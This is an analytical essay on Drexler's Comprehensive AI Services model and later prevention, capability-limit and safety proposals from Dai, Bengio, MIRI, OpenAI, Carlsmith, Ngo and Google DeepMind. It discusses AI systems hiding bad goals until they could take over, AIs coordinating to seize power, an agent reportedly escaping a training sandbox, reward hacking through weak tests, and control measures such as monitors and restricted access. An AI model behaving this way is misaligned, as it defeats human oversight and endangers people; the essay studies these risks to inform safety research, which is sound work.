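1. Red teams use superintelligent services to invent attacks, and blue teams use them to invent defences. Their simulations can be generous to attackers about what kinds of attack are possible, while giving the defenders far more resources. The aim is to learn what the defenders need to win with a wide margin.
2. Governments or other institutions deploy the winning defences before anyone needs them, with more equipment and computing power than they are likely to need.
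3. Surveillance tracks the physical capabilities of people and systems that may be untrustworthy. It has to collect enough to put a reliable upper limit on the harm each of them could do.
4. Security services act to block threats. Crude ones would need harsh interventions or tight limits on what people may own, and Drexler hoped that well-designed ones could be milder.

Drexler wanted these protections to be purely defensive. States now protect themselves partly through deterrence, with weapons that frighten their neighbours, who arm themselves in return. He thought superintelligent services might make it possible to protect everyone without that effect. He also noted that some operating systems already come with mathematical proofs of their security guarantees, so even a superintelligent hacker would not necessarily be able to break into everything.

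None of this requires aligning a superintelligent agent. Drexler compared it with the older idea that an aligned agent would take control of the world and improve it according to human values. He argued that nobody can define those values in a way most people would accept, or build a system most people would trust with the job, and that powerful states would probably attack anyone they caught trying.

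Drexler's own plan has political difficulties of a similar size. It asks the great powers to accept thorough surveillance and a security system strong enough to stop any of them. He acknowledged that the plan raises questions about constitutions, enforcement and the coexistence of different legal orders, and that he had only sketched it. He hoped that powerful actors would be cautious enough to find a solution they could all accept. Researchers who pursue this plan need to work on those institutions as well as the technology, and to find out in which areas defence can win. In computer security, a proof may be enough to show that a defence works, but biology offers nothing like a proof that a population is safe from every possible pathogen.

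### Dai's objection to the period of preparation

Drexler's summary of this strategy includes the phrase "unopposed preparation". Dai's second major objection is that the unopposed period may never happen. The argument runs as follows:

1. The defences need a period in which responsible people have superintelligent services and nobody has a unified agent.
2. Drexler argued that such services can come before such agents. That doesn't establish that the gap will be long.
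3. Once the services exist, so do the parts of an agent. Somebody can connect a planner to an executor, or hire AI services to design an agent from scratch.
4. Some people have a strong reason to hurry, because an agent that arrives before the defences might be able to take over the world.
5. Agents will therefore appear at nearly the same time as the services, and the defenders will have no time to prepare.

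In the notation above, Dai expects A to be about equal to S. If so, the defences come too late, because D is certainly more than zero.

Shah first replied on Drexler's behalf that a hastily built agent wouldn't be able to take over the world, because it wouldn't be much more capable than all the existing services together. Dai answered that in this case the long discussion of special defences was unnecessary, because ordinary police and armies would already have to deal with people who use superintelligent services and could deal with agents in the same way. Since Drexler called for special preparation, he must have expected a real danger and a delay. Dai's best guess was that Drexler based the expected delay on his claim that unified agents need conceptual breakthroughs and services don't.

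Shah then suggested that the early chapters gave Drexler's core beliefs, while later ones, including this one, were more like responses to particular arguments. So the defences may be a reply to people who insist that agents will be stronger than services. This reading makes Drexler more consistent, but it also means that the plan has the least support if agents do turn out to be stronger, which is when people would need it most.

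Shah also tried to defend the delay, arguing that existing methods produced systems that optimise over a limited time and that nobody knew how to extend them to very long plans. Dai asked why this breakthrough should come later than all the others that comprehensive services need. Shah answered that machine learning seemed much better at learning tasks than at explicit reasoning, and that people are good at building things from parts they understand, which favours services. He offered these arguments as possible sources of an intuition, and agreed that they weren't strong enough to convince everyone.

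His more interesting reply was that a planner connected to an executor is not the agent Drexler had in mind. The whole design of Drexler's unified agent serves one goal, and the agent resists attempts to change that goal. The assembled system does whatever its user asks the planner for, and people can read the plan and run it past an approval model before the executor receives it. Shah conceded that this didn't clearly solve any major problem. It helps a careful user, but Dai was imagining somebody who removes every feature meant for human readers to build an agent quickly.

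Peter McCluskey, another commenter, thought the answer was to limit who has access. He first read Drexler as rejecting any planner that accepts a goal as broad as "cure cancer", since people are supposed to break such goals into narrower ones. After rereading, he decided that Drexler imagined powerful strategic planners, but expected senior decision makers to use them and restrict everyone else's access. The services open to the public would then have to be too limited to combine into an agent. McCluskey said that a robot car, a translator, an aircraft designer and a theorem prover don't sound dangerous in combination, but he had looked for risks for only a few minutes and wanted a better argument. This answer also assumes that relatively responsible organisations develop services well before anyone else develops something equally powerful. McCluskey found that assumption plausible, but called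 it one of the weakest parts of Drexler's analysis.

Dai seems mostly right that people can easily assemble agents. Companies in 2026 sell services that include general models that write and carry out plans, and customers turn these models into agents with ordinary software. The public did not get McCluskey's collection of harmless specialists. So the gap between services and equally capable agents is very small, at least at current levels of ability.

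Dai's conclusion also assumes that the first agents can overpower everyone else. An agent built from public services faces opponents who have the same services and often much more computing power. Defenders may not need an unopposed period if they keep a large enough lead in resources. This approach is closer to Shah's first reply than to Drexler's plan, and it works only where defence is not much harder than attack. It also requires defenders to keep preparing as both services and agents improve.

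### Prevention from different premises

Several groups now work on preventing open-ended agents. Most of them don't share Drexler's forecast, and their reasons affect what they want to build or forbid.

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and colleagues argue that current training methods could produce agents that deceive people and try to preserve themselves. They recommend instead building a "Scientist AI" that explains the world without acting in it. It consists of a world model that generates theories to explain the data and an inference system that uses those theories to answer questions.

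Given a question x and data D, the system estimates the probability of an answer y by summing P(y | x, T) × P(T | D) over all theories T. Each theory counts in proportion to how well the evidence supports it, which keeps the system from being overconfident when several theories fit. If a theory with a 5% probability implies that an experiment would be catastrophic, the answer includes that 5% risk, whereas a system that uses only the most likely theory would miss it.

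Bengio and colleagues want scientists to use the Scientist AI for research, including research on AI safety, and also want it to serve as a guardrail. When an agent proposes an action, the Scientist AI estimates the probability that it causes harm, and the action goes ahead only if that probability is below a fixed threshold. The proposal gives people the benefits of advanced AI without an agent, which weakens the incentive to build one, and it helps control the agents that others build anyway.

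Drexler would probably call the Scientist AI a service. But Drexler's model allows any number of agents with bounded tasks, while Bengio tries to keep goals out of the system altogether. Dai's point about assembly still applies, since a reckless user can ask a very good question-answering system what to do next and connect the answers to the internet. So even with better non-agentic systems, we would still need rules about what people connect them to.

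Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, makes the case for such rules in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He thinks the danger comes from combining high autonomy, generality and intelligence in one system. Systems with one or two of these properties can be very useful tools. He wants governments to bar systems that have all three, and compares this with the limits societies have placed on nuclear weapons and human genetic engineering.

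Aguirre's proposals include a record of who has large amounts of computing power, a cap of 10^27 operations on training a model, and a separate cap on the speed at which anyone may run one. Developers whose systems combine the three properties would face strict liability, meaning they would pay for harm even if they weren't careless. Developers of narrower, weaker or more passive systems would face less liability. These rules are meant to weaken the incentive, and they would steer companies towards something quite like the services model. Aguirre thinks governments have to make and enforce this choice, because he expects the race between companies to lead otherwise to the systems he wants to stop.

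MIRI argues for prohibition from nearly the opposite premises to Drexler's. Its researchers expect unified agents to arrive if development continues, and don't think anyone knows how to align them. In November 2025 they published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would have a coalition led by the United States and China limit the size of training runs, track AI chips, and ban research that brings superintelligence closer. People could keep using existing AI applications.

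The draft caps training at 10^24 operations, a thousand times lower than Aguirre's cap. The difference makes sense given what each side believes. If dangerous agents are a distinct kind of system that people can choose not to build, a government can allow a lot of computation and regulate how developers use it. MIRI expects dangerous goals to emerge from capable systems whether or not their developers want them, so it has little use for a rule that depends on telling tools from agents and needs to limit the computation itself.

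Somebody who accepts the services model can expect a ban on open-ended agents to sacrifice little, since services would provide nearly everything that people want from AI. MIRI expects a ban to stop a lot of useful progress as well, but supports it because it thinks the alternative is probably extinction. These views lead to different research priorities, because a narrow ban on agents depends on good definitions of an agent, while MIRI's broader ban depends mainly on ways to verify that rival states are keeping their word.

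### Limits on capability

In late November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed a further kind of limit in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want companies to keep building smarter AI but to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

They gave a reason that doesn't depend on whether alignment is hard. In *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, Faisal (2026) quotes their remark that even perfectly aligned AI may be beyond human control if it is vastly beyond human understanding. This is close to Dai's concern about human judgement, because a system may do what people ask when they no longer understand enough to ask for the right things.

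The limits would loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. A company could pass each threshold only after showing that its safeguards are good enough. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that the proposal ties the first threshold to people's ability to monitor the models. Altman and Brockman didn't say where that threshold should be, who would check that companies comply, or what would happen to companies that didn't.

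They want the rules to be shared so that careful companies don't fall behind. OpenAI says that it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from a training sandbox, and that the pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage. A company can pause like that occasionally, but it is unlikely to keep doing so if its rivals don't.

Their suggested yardstick is perplexity, which Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed a week earlier. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. It equals e^L, where the loss L is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each word or word fragment that actually came next. A model that always gives the right continuation a probability of one tenth has a perplexity of 10. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit on capability would be a minimum perplexity that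 companies agree not to go below until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a certain milestone.

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures in return for OpenAI's and said he was eager to work on shared measures. He agreed that loss is an excellent research tool, because it helps developers forecast how strong a model will be after its first stage of training, in which it learns to predict text.

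Kaplan thinks loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit, though, and a complete system of limits would have to make up for them. He also points out that loss doesn't depend on the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, which teaches models skills such as writing code and solving scientific problems. A company could therefore respect a limit on loss and still make its models more capable in the second stage.

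A limit on perplexity should worry anyone who takes the services model seriously. Drexler thought that broad knowledge is harmless in itself and that danger comes from what developers train a system to pursue. Perplexity measures something close to knowledge. Limiting it would restrict an excellent translator as much as the model inside an open-ended agent, and companies would remain free to put more effort into training that rewards models for getting results. By Drexler's reasoning, limits should apply to how long a system may act on its own, what resources it can use, and how open-ended its task is. No single number measures these things, which is probably why perplexity is attractive.

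Kaplan and Drexler also seem to disagree about automated research. Drexler was willing to let it run fast with little oversight, while Kaplan wrote that, given the uncertainties about alignment, people must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight. The disagreement may be smaller than it looks, because Drexler did want people to monitor the research from outside. But an outside monitor has to understand what the research is producing, and OpenAI wants to test that ability before each step.

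### Avoiding the problem and solving it

Carlsmith, in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, gives names to what these strategies would achieve. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, starts from two goals. Safety means that AI systems don't end up in control against the wishes of the people who made them. Benefits means that people can get the main good things that superintelligent AI could do for them. The problem is that going for the benefits can destroy safety. He then separates three ways to succeed:

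- People *avoid* the alignment problem if they stay safe and never build superintelligent agents.
- They *handle* it if they build such agents and stay safe, but can't safely use most of what the agents can do. They might use them only for mathematics, for example.
- They *solve* it if they build such agents, stay safe, get the main benefits, and can safely draw on the agents' main abilities.

Carlsmith lists several ways to get the benefits while avoiding the problem, including AI that isn't agentic, agents with narrow or uneven abilities, agents that care only about the short term, and enhanced human thinking. These may be slower or more expensive. He calls the result a victory if people still get the main benefits, and "costly non-failure" if they stay safe without them. The services model and the Scientist AI are meant to achieve a victory by avoidance. Under MIRI's treaty, people would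 accept costly non-failure, at least for as long as the treaty lasted.

Under his definitions, access to the benefits is also enough even if a totalitarian government then uses the AI mainly for bad ends. Prevention could therefore avoid the alignment problem completely and still leave people facing all the misuse that Drexler warned about.

Carlsmith cares most about "transition benefits", the ways advanced AI could help people get through the arrival of still more advanced AI. They include safer designs, better coordination between governments, and wiser decisions about what to do next. This resembles Drexler's hope that services would build the defences. Avoidance can be an unstable strategy because people who forgo the benefits also forgo this help, and they still have to stop everyone else from building agents.

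Although Carlsmith wants avoidance to remain an option, he devotes most of his work to solving the problem. He allows that avoiding it might have been the better strategy, but he thinks people may well build superintelligent agents quite soon, and he wants to be prepared.

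## The case for keeping agent alignment at the centre

Someone can accept much of Drexler's model and still want most technical researchers to keep working on agents. Ngo made this case in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* as a series of fallback positions, each of which is meant to hold even if the one before it fails:

1. The first strongly superhuman AI will probably be a unified agent with open-ended goals.
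2. If a system of services gets there first, it will behave much more like such an agent than Drexler expects.
3. Even if it doesn't, technical researchers will do more good by concentrating on superintelligent agents that pursue unbounded goals.

Ngo needs only one of the three arguments to be right, so anyone who wants to move effort away from agents has to answer all of them. If each argument had an even chance of being right and they were independent, the probability that at least one was right would be 87.5%.

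The three positions aren't really independent, though. Ngo expects systems that learn their own internal structure to outperform systems whose parts people specify and understand. That is a large part of the case for the first position. It also supports the second, because a competitive system of services might need a powerful overseer to combine them, and the third, because it's one reason to expect agents to overtake services later. If Drexler is right that dividing up the work sacrifices little performance, all three are weaker. The third is probably the hardest to refute, since it could still hold if services had a long head start.

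### The leverage argument

The third position starts from the claim that services only postpone the problem. People will eventually have the technology to build unified agents that maximise something without limit. Ngo expects these agents to overtake services because they will have a more efficient internal structure and work harder at improving themselves. Ngo wouldn't rely on global coordination to prevent this, because it's hard and people are generally bad at it. If this is right, research on agents would still be needed after decades of safe services.

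Ngo also thinks that, if both kinds of superintelligence exist, services are significantly less likely than agents to cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or something similarly final, and guesses that Drexler would agree. Research on agents can therefore reduce the total risk more, even if it removes a smaller share of the risk it addresses. In Ngo's illustration, cutting a 50% risk by a tenth removes 5 percentage points, while cutting a 5% risk by nine tenths removes only 4.5.

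These figures don't take into account how likely each kind of world is. The following extension is only an illustration, and it isn't Ngo's. Let p be the probability that the world stays service-based through the dangerous period. The risk of catastrophe is 5% if it does and 50% if it doesn't. A given amount of research on services cuts the first risk by a fraction s, and the same amount of research on agents cuts the second by a fraction a. The expected reductions are:

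- p × 5% × s for research on services
- (1 − p) × 50% × a for research on agents

Write k for s/a, which is how many times more tractable the work on services is. Research on services then wins if p is greater than 10/(10 + k):

| Tractability of service work compared with agent work | Service work wins if p is above |
|---|---|
| Equal | 91% |
| Five times as high | 67% |
| Ten times as high | 50% |

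So a person who gives Drexler's forecast an 80% chance should still prefer research on agents to research on services if the two are equally tractable. Research on services becomes the better choice once it is more than 2.5 times as tractable. That ratio is plausible, because researchers can run experiments on services today, while the agents that worry Ngo don't exist yet.

The comparison so far is about where to put the next bit of effort, and if everyone followed it, all effort would go to one kind of work. But the best ideas in a field tend to get used up. Suppose returns are logarithmic, so that each doubling of effort brings the same further reduction. With equal tractability and p at 80%, the weights are 0.8 × 5 = 4 for work on services and 0.2 × 50 = 10 for work on agent alignment. If x is the share of effort that goes to services, the best split maximises 4 ln(x) + 10 ln(1 − x),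 which gives x = 4/14, or about 29%.

Even on a forecast quite favourable to Drexler, agents get most of the effort. But 29% is a substantial share, and Ngo claimed only that services shouldn't be the main focus.

### What the sum leaves out

The biggest omission is work that helps in both worlds. With p at 80%, the total risk is 14%, with 4 points from the service-based world and 10 from the agent-based world. A method that cuts the risk by a tenth in both worlds removes 1.4 points, compared with 1 point if it works only on agents and 0.4 if it works only on services. If much safety research helps in both worlds, the split between the two fields matters less than it appears from the table.

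The sum also treats p as fixed, though people can change it. Raising p from 80% to 90% lowers the total risk from 14% to 9.5%. This 4.5-point reduction is larger than the 4 points that would be removed by making the service-based world perfectly safe. That is a reason for rules against open-ended agents, and for research that helps services compete with them.

Ngo's 5% risk for a service-based world may also be much too low if dangerous services arrive before protective ones, as Dai feared. If the risk is instead 20% and tractability is equal, service work is the better choice once p is above 71%. Pessimism about services is therefore a reason to work on them, but also a reason not to steer the world towards them.

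Finally, the sum omits the reliability work that companies will pay for anyway, which leaves less for safety researchers to add. John Wentworth makes a more general version of this argument in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022). Engineers usually try a design, see what goes wrong, and repeat until it works. If this is enough to make AI safe, people will probably survive, so Wentworth wants researchers to concentrate on the cases where it isn't enough.

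There are several ways for trial and error to fail:

- People can hide problems without fixing them. An executive who pays programmers for fewer error messages will get software that fails silently. Wentworth thinks that training AI on human ratings has the same effect, because it favours whatever mistakes the raters overlook.
- People can fail to ask the right question. Somebody asks an AI system to design a cheap fusion generator for the garage, and it works exactly as promised. Nobody thought to ask whether the design could easily be turned into a bomb.
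- Harm can take too long to show up. Leaded petrol did make engines run more smoothly, and no short laboratory test would have revealed what it did to people over decades.

Wentworth's argument supports Ngo's conclusion only indirectly. The generator in his example comes from a service that completed a bounded task perfectly, and leaded petrol involves no agent. His argument favours research on problems that testing won't reveal, which arise in both agent alignment and the safety of AI services. It is also strongest if trial and error either clearly works or clearly fails. If the difficulty is somewhere in between, a few more rounds of testing by safety researchers could determine whether trial and error succeeds.

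### Small failures before large ones

Drexler was more hopeful about trial and error. He granted that nobody in 2019 could know what later AI developers would discover, but thought people could predict the kinds of things those developers would know. In his view, by the time anyone builds a very powerful system, its developers will have worked with many similar, weaker ones, and will know how those systems tend to fail and how often they behave unexpectedly.

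Drexler expected small failures to come before large ones, and he gave examples. Small aircraft crashed before large aircraft did, and low-power nuclear chain reactions came before nuclear explosions. In machine vision, programs misread handwritten digits before more advanced ones mislabelled photographs, and both came before the vision systems of self-driving cars. He expected new abilities to follow the same pattern. A type of AI that could produce an enormous surprise would already have produced some impressive ones, so another would not catch its developers completely off guard.

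He also thought developers would notice failures, because they measure performance, compare versions and keep track of what goes wrong. They might decide to tolerate a strange failure, but they wouldn't ignore it. People who plan for AI risks therefore shouldn't assume that future developers will know only what present ones do.

Drexler warned that if computers are already powerful enough for broadly superhuman performance once the right software arrives, change could be faster than ever before. He thought informed caution could still keep surprises from being unavoidable. But elsewhere in his report, he estimated that a machine sold for $150,000 in 2017 probably had at least the raw computing capacity of a human brain. By that estimate, computers may already have been powerful enough when he wrote the warning.

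Drexler's nuclear example also offers limited comfort. Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, describes the 1954 Castle Bravo test, in which the United States set off a thermonuclear bomb on Bikini Atoll. The designers expected a yield of 6 megatons and got 15. The fallout killed people and exposed more than a thousand others to serious radiation. Smaller explosions had come first, as Drexler would predict, and physicists had learned a great deal from them, but not enough to get this bomb's yield right.

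### The first critical try

Weapons designers could at least learn from Castle Bravo. The case against relying on trial and error is that the decisive failure of a superintelligent system may leave nobody to learn from it. MIRI's *The Problem* (2025), an introduction to the risk of extinction from AI, puts the argument roughly like this:

1. Many of the problems of aligning a superintelligent system don't show up in systems too weak to be dangerous.
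2. A system that has no chance of taking over is in a different situation from one that does. If it has bad goals and understands its position, its best strategy is to behave well and wait.
3. Tests in safe conditions therefore say little about what it would do with real power. MIRI compares them to letting a candidate for high office hold power in a board game while knowing that people are watching.
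4. Developers can train a system until its bad behaviour disappears, but this may only drive the underlying tendencies out of sight.
5. A good theory could connect behaviour in tests with behaviour afterwards. Nobody has one, and the only full test of it would be to give a superintelligent system the chance to take over.
6. Developers therefore have to get many things right on the "first critical try", and the cost of failing may be extinction.

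The argument depends mostly on its second step, which requires the system to have goals that extend beyond its current task. A translation system that returns to a saved state after each document would gain nothing by waiting. Drexler could therefore accept that the argument applies to unified agents and treat it as another reason not to build them. It threatens his own programme only if services can also acquire such goals.

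Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, wrote a longer defence of the idea in May 2026, *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence). One of his examples is the Viking 1 lander, which NASA built so that engineers could repair its software by radio after it reached Mars. In 1982, an update they sent to protect its battery accidentally overwrote the software that pointed its antenna. This cut off the radio link they needed to fix the error, and they never regained contact.

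NASA lost the Mars Observer three days before it was due to enter orbit. The best guess is that propellant vapour leaked through a valve during eleven months in space and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA had experience from earlier probes, could test equipment in vacuum chambers, and knew the relevant physics extremely well. Yudkowsky says that this knowledge wasn't sufficient, and that people understand AI systems far less well than NASA understood space.

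### How much carries over

In *On first critical tries in AI alignment* (2024), Carlsmith separates several claims that people tend to conflate. One is that people have to avoid a final catastrophe the first time. That is true of every existential risk, and it is alarming only if failure is reasonably likely. A sip from a new bottle of water is a critical try in the same sense, because the water could be poisoned. Another claim is that people can't learn from failures at all, which is false, since they might catch an AI system attempting to take over and study what happened.

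The disputed claim is that people can't learn *enough* from situations with lower stakes. Sometimes they can. The Moon landing worked the first time, after a lot of practice in less dangerous conditions that were similar enough. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay similarly argued that the disagreement is about how much knowledge transfers, and that historical analogies can't settle how much does. Yudkowsky had given the example of France, which got only one chance to find out that its Maginot Line of forts wouldn't stop a German invasion. Another commenter pointed out that Germany also got only one chance, and its plan worked.

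Buck Shlegeris, who runs the safety organisation Redwood Research, gave a more detailed argument in a discussion with Yudkowsky under MIRI's essay. He distinguished the level of ability at which AI systems start to plot against people from the level at which they could succeed. If plotting starts well before systems could succeed, researchers can observe it in the weaker systems and test remedies. If it starts well after, people will have very capable systems that aren't plotting and can help with the problem. The worst case is that the two levels are about the same, or that progress between them is very fast. Shlegeris saw no strong reason to expect the two levels to coincide.

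Yudkowsky answered with invented numbers. He supposed that two dozen things change between AI systems that can't kill everyone and systems that can. In his example, researchers see early signs of twelve of these changes and imagine six more. The other six surprise them, and a third of the solutions that worked in testing fail. He thinks that would be enough for everyone to die.

Another commenter objected that two thirds of the safeguards still working should be plenty. Both views can be right, depending on how the safeguards fit together. Suppose there are six safeguards, each with an independent two-in-three chance of still working. If people need all six, the chance of success is (2/3)^6, or about 9%. If any one of them is enough, it is 1 − (1/3)^6, or about 99.9%. Drexler's separate critics and limited roles are meant to create the second situation. But a capable opponent would look for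 a single flaw that affects every safeguard, which would put people back in something close to the first.

Shlegeris also said he would be more pessimistic, and expect further surprises, if strange new behaviour appeared at every tenfold increase in effective computing power and researchers couldn't find it in weaker models even when they went back to look. Yudkowsky thought this was the wrong test, because a warning sign doesn't help if people miss it. He would count what they failed to anticipate. Researchers could keep both kinds of record. Drexler had asked for something similar, a study of past technological surprises and of how people in AI research anticipate new ones.

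### A first try for a world of services

A different response is to prevent the critical try. Carlsmith defines the critical try as the first time AI has a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning it could take over if it tried. He thinks people should aim never to let a single system reach that position, by keeping the rest of the world strong enough to resist it. Drexler's defences have the same purpose.

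A group of AI systems is harder to keep out of a position to take over than a single system. If people need some AI systems to hold others in check, all of them together might be able to take over if they coordinated. Carlsmith also considers systems that never communicate. A war or natural disaster could give many of them a reason to grab power at about the same time, and people might not be able to deal with all of them at once. None of these systems would have to be much more powerful than the rest.

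So a service-based world could have a first critical try too, if its services include capable agents with goals of their own. This strengthens the case for research on agents, but also changes what that research should cover. Carlsmith thinks the study of coordination between AI systems is neglected, and that preventing such coordination could be an important line of defence while the systems are only somewhat superhuman. He expects preventing it to be difficult once they are highly superintelligent.

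### When a larger risk is harder to reduce

MIRI's pessimism leads it to want governments to halt progress towards superintelligence, rather than to ask for more research on agents at the expense of everything else. Its research leaders put the chance of human extinction above 90% without an aggressive policy response. They think alignment could take several generations of researchers, and they doubt that researchers in even a well-funded crash programme could tell the right solutions from the fatal ones.

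This is awkward for the leverage argument, which assumes that large risks are about as easy to cut by a given fraction as small ones. That may not be so if the risk is large because the problem is extremely hard. Suppose that a research programme halves the odds of catastrophe. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so halving them has different effects on different risks:

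| Risk before | Risk after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.6% | 2.4 points |
| 50% | 33.3% | 16.7 points |
| 90% | 81.8% | 8.2 points |
| 99% | 98.0% | 1.0 point |

On this assumption, alignment research reduces risk most when the risk is intermediate, like Ngo's 50%, and has almost no effect when disaster is nearly certain. The case for keeping agent alignment at the centre is therefore strongest for people who think that agents are very dangerous but that the problem can still be solved. People as pessimistic as MIRI have more reason to work on halting AI development.

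### A research agenda more than a forecast

Ngo held the third position less firmly than the other two. It applies only to technical researchers, so it doesn't imply that lawyers or officials should neglect services.

Ngo also saw strengths in the model. It makes people say what they would use advanced AI for, when they might otherwise imagine it apart from any plan to develop or sell it. But Ngo worried that Drexler had replaced one vague concept, artificial general intelligence, with another, because the word "service" is much less clear when applied to a system that can do most of what a government does than to a translator. Ngo concluded that the model may describe the early steps towards general AI well, but is worse at describing the later period that seemed most dangerous.

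That is why Ngo valued the model more as a research agenda than as a forecast. Researchers don't have to believe Drexler's predictions to find out how modular, bounded systems are safer or more dangerous than the alternatives. With the risks of 5% and 50% used above, work that makes a service-based world ten percentage points more likely lowers the overall risk by 4.5 percentage points, whether that world's initial probability is 20% or 80%.

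## Mixed positions and research that helps either way

Several of the people who engaged most closely with Drexler's report accepted only part of it, and the research they recommend depends on which part they accepted. Rohin Shah agreed with the report in expecting services to come first, since structured approaches tend to be available sooner and need less computing power. But he thought integrated systems would replace these services, one task at a time, once developers had enough data and computing power and large enough models.

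### Shah's two axes

After publishing his summary of Drexler's report, Shah exchanged emails with Drexler and posted some of them in the comments. His main takeaway was that there are two separate questions. The first is whether AI systems will be transparent, modular and structured, or opaque and integrated. The second, which applies only to integrated systems, is whether they will have the long-term goals of the classic dangerous agent.

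This gives three cases. Shah didn't attach a research programme to each, but the priorities follow fairly directly:

1. Systems are modular. People can watch what passes between the parts, so the main dangers are faulty parts, bad combinations and misuse. Service reliability research and governance of use come first.
2. Systems are integrated, but each pursues only a bounded task. There are no readable channels between parts any more. Researchers need to find out what a system has learned on the inside (interpretability research), help people judge work they can't easily check, and train systems in ways that don't reward long-range plans.
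3. Systems are integrated and have long-term goals. Agent alignment research becomes central, along with ways to contain an agent if alignment fails.

Shah and Drexler disagreed about modularity. Shah wasn't sure how much they disagreed about goals, because he also thought it reasonable to predict that integrated systems would specialise in bounded tasks and wouldn't search broadly for long-term plans. He seems to have thought integrated systems with bounded tasks most likely, a view that differs from both Drexler's and the classic one. When a commenter asked whether people would never need to design a human-friendly superintelligent agent, Shah thought that fairly unlikely. He thought it much more likely that they would never need to design a friendly *goal-directed* one.

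Shah still had two worries. The first was learned goals, which make it hard to tell the second case from the third without studying what training produces. The second was systems that learn or plan while in use. Drexler had pointed out that a released system only carries out what it learned earlier, but Shah replied that even a fixed system can plan if it has an external memory. Many agents in 2026 keep notes in external memory, so the objection has become more relevant.

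Modularity is also a matter of degree. One commenter imagined a language service used by text classifiers, a keyboard's autocorrect and a translator. Each could send its errors back to the language service, so the whole network would learn together. Shah broadly agreed that this was possible, and said the main problem would be opacity, because the language service would gradually adapt its internal representations to its customers and make them harder for people to read. From the outside there would still be four services, so an inspector who counted modules could badly overestimate how much the modules reveal.

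In Shah's summary, safety researchers would work out and codify the best development practices during the service-based period. He had no strong opinion on whether people should pursue services even if integrated systems will eventually beat them. Another commenter argued that they should, because every research dollar spent on a bounded service is not spent on an unbounded agent. This argument works best if the two need different research, so it is much weaker now that developers build both on the same general models.

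### What Google DeepMind took on in 2025

Six years later Shah was the first author of a plan for a whole company. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, set out how Google DeepMind means to prevent harms severe enough to significantly damage humanity. They distinguished four kinds of risk and took on two:

| Risk | What happens | Taken on? | Reason |
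|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A user deliberately causes harm with AI | Yes | An adversary works against the safeguards |
| Misalignment | An AI system knowingly causes harm its developer didn't intend | Yes | The AI system itself is the adversary |
| Mistakes | An AI system causes harm without knowing it | No | Ordinary safety engineering should make severe harm very unlikely |
| Structural risks | Harm comes from many people, organisations or AI systems interacting, with no single one at fault | No | Each problem needs its own approach, often with new norms or institutions |

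The two omissions are close to the problems that would rank near the top under the services model, which are faulty services and services that interact badly. Shah and colleagues don't deny these problems, but their threshold for severe harm is very high (a self-driving car crash falls below it), and they think developers already know how to deal with mistakes. Developers can test a system in stages, keep it out of extreme situations, or use a "shield" that checks each action before it takes effect, as engineers did with an AI system that cooled data centres.

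Google DeepMind admits two exceptions. An AI system doing research might invent something disastrous without realising it, such as "mirror life" (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Armies may also use AI in high-stakes situations because their rivals do. In both cases, a service could be doing exactly the job it was assigned, so someone who expects services to prevail has reason to study mistakes more than Google DeepMind planned.

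The structural risks that Shah and colleagues list include a gradual handover of political and economic responsibility to AI, and a world in which everyone asks the same assistant for moral advice. These resemble Wei Dai's worries about human judgement. Shah and colleagues leave them to others because a developer can't solve them alone, and call governance "equally if not more important" than the technical work. When announcing the paper, Google DeepMind (2025) called it a starting point for conversations with the wider industry.

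They plan two lines of defence against misalignment. Developers first try to train a model with the right goals, then assume this may have failed and treat the model like an employee who might be a spy. For instance, a coding agent might be able to read the whole internet but write only to a short list of sites. No company could restrict a human programmer so tightly, because a programmer's job is too varied. In practice, this puts a possibly misaligned general model inside something like a bounded service.

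Shah and colleagues also cite Drexler, under the heading of "bounded autonomy". They agree that most things people want from AI, such as cures for diseases, need deep expertise but rarely full autonomy, so keeping AI systems closer to tools or services arguably doesn't give up too much value. However, they list this among design choices that help but aren't enough. Users may resist it if they have to read and decide more. Shah and colleagues want researchers to measure such drawbacks on realistic tasks and then reduce them.

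They take up Shah's question about goals by distinguishing short horizons from long ones. Misalignment is easier to find and fix when a system has no long-term goal, as when an assistant flatters its user. They most fear a system that pursues an unwanted long-term goal and deliberately hides it. This can happen only if developers reward the wrong thing, the system can plan, and training produces a long-term goal. They considered the first two conditions common or very likely. They rated the third anywhere from "very unlikely to plausible" and had not yet seen it happen.

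One of their research topics, short-horizon training, could make long-term goals less likely. Suppose an agent writes tests t for a program and then writes the program c. Ordinary training rewards the final result, R(t, c), so the agent can do well by writing tests that almost any program would pass. In short-horizon training, an overseer gives the tests a separate score, A(t), and developers train the test-writing step on that score alone. The agent then gains nothing later from weak tests. The overseer doesn't have to notice the trick, because weak tests look less useful than good ones. Sebastian Farquhar, one of the co-authors, and others found that this can prevent such multi-step cheating. However, a simple version may produce agents that can't plan far ahead, which might not matter much for a bounded service.

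Shah and colleagues also thought powerful AI might arrive by 2030, so they favoured methods that developers can quickly add to existing systems. They left out agent foundations, the kind of theory MIRI used to work on, though they consider it worth funding as a longer-term bet. Much like Drexler, they expected abilities to grow without very large jumps, which would let them test their methods on weaker systems first. They differ from Drexler mainly in doubting that giving a powerful system a bounded task is enough to make it safe.

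### Dividing hard questions into easier ones

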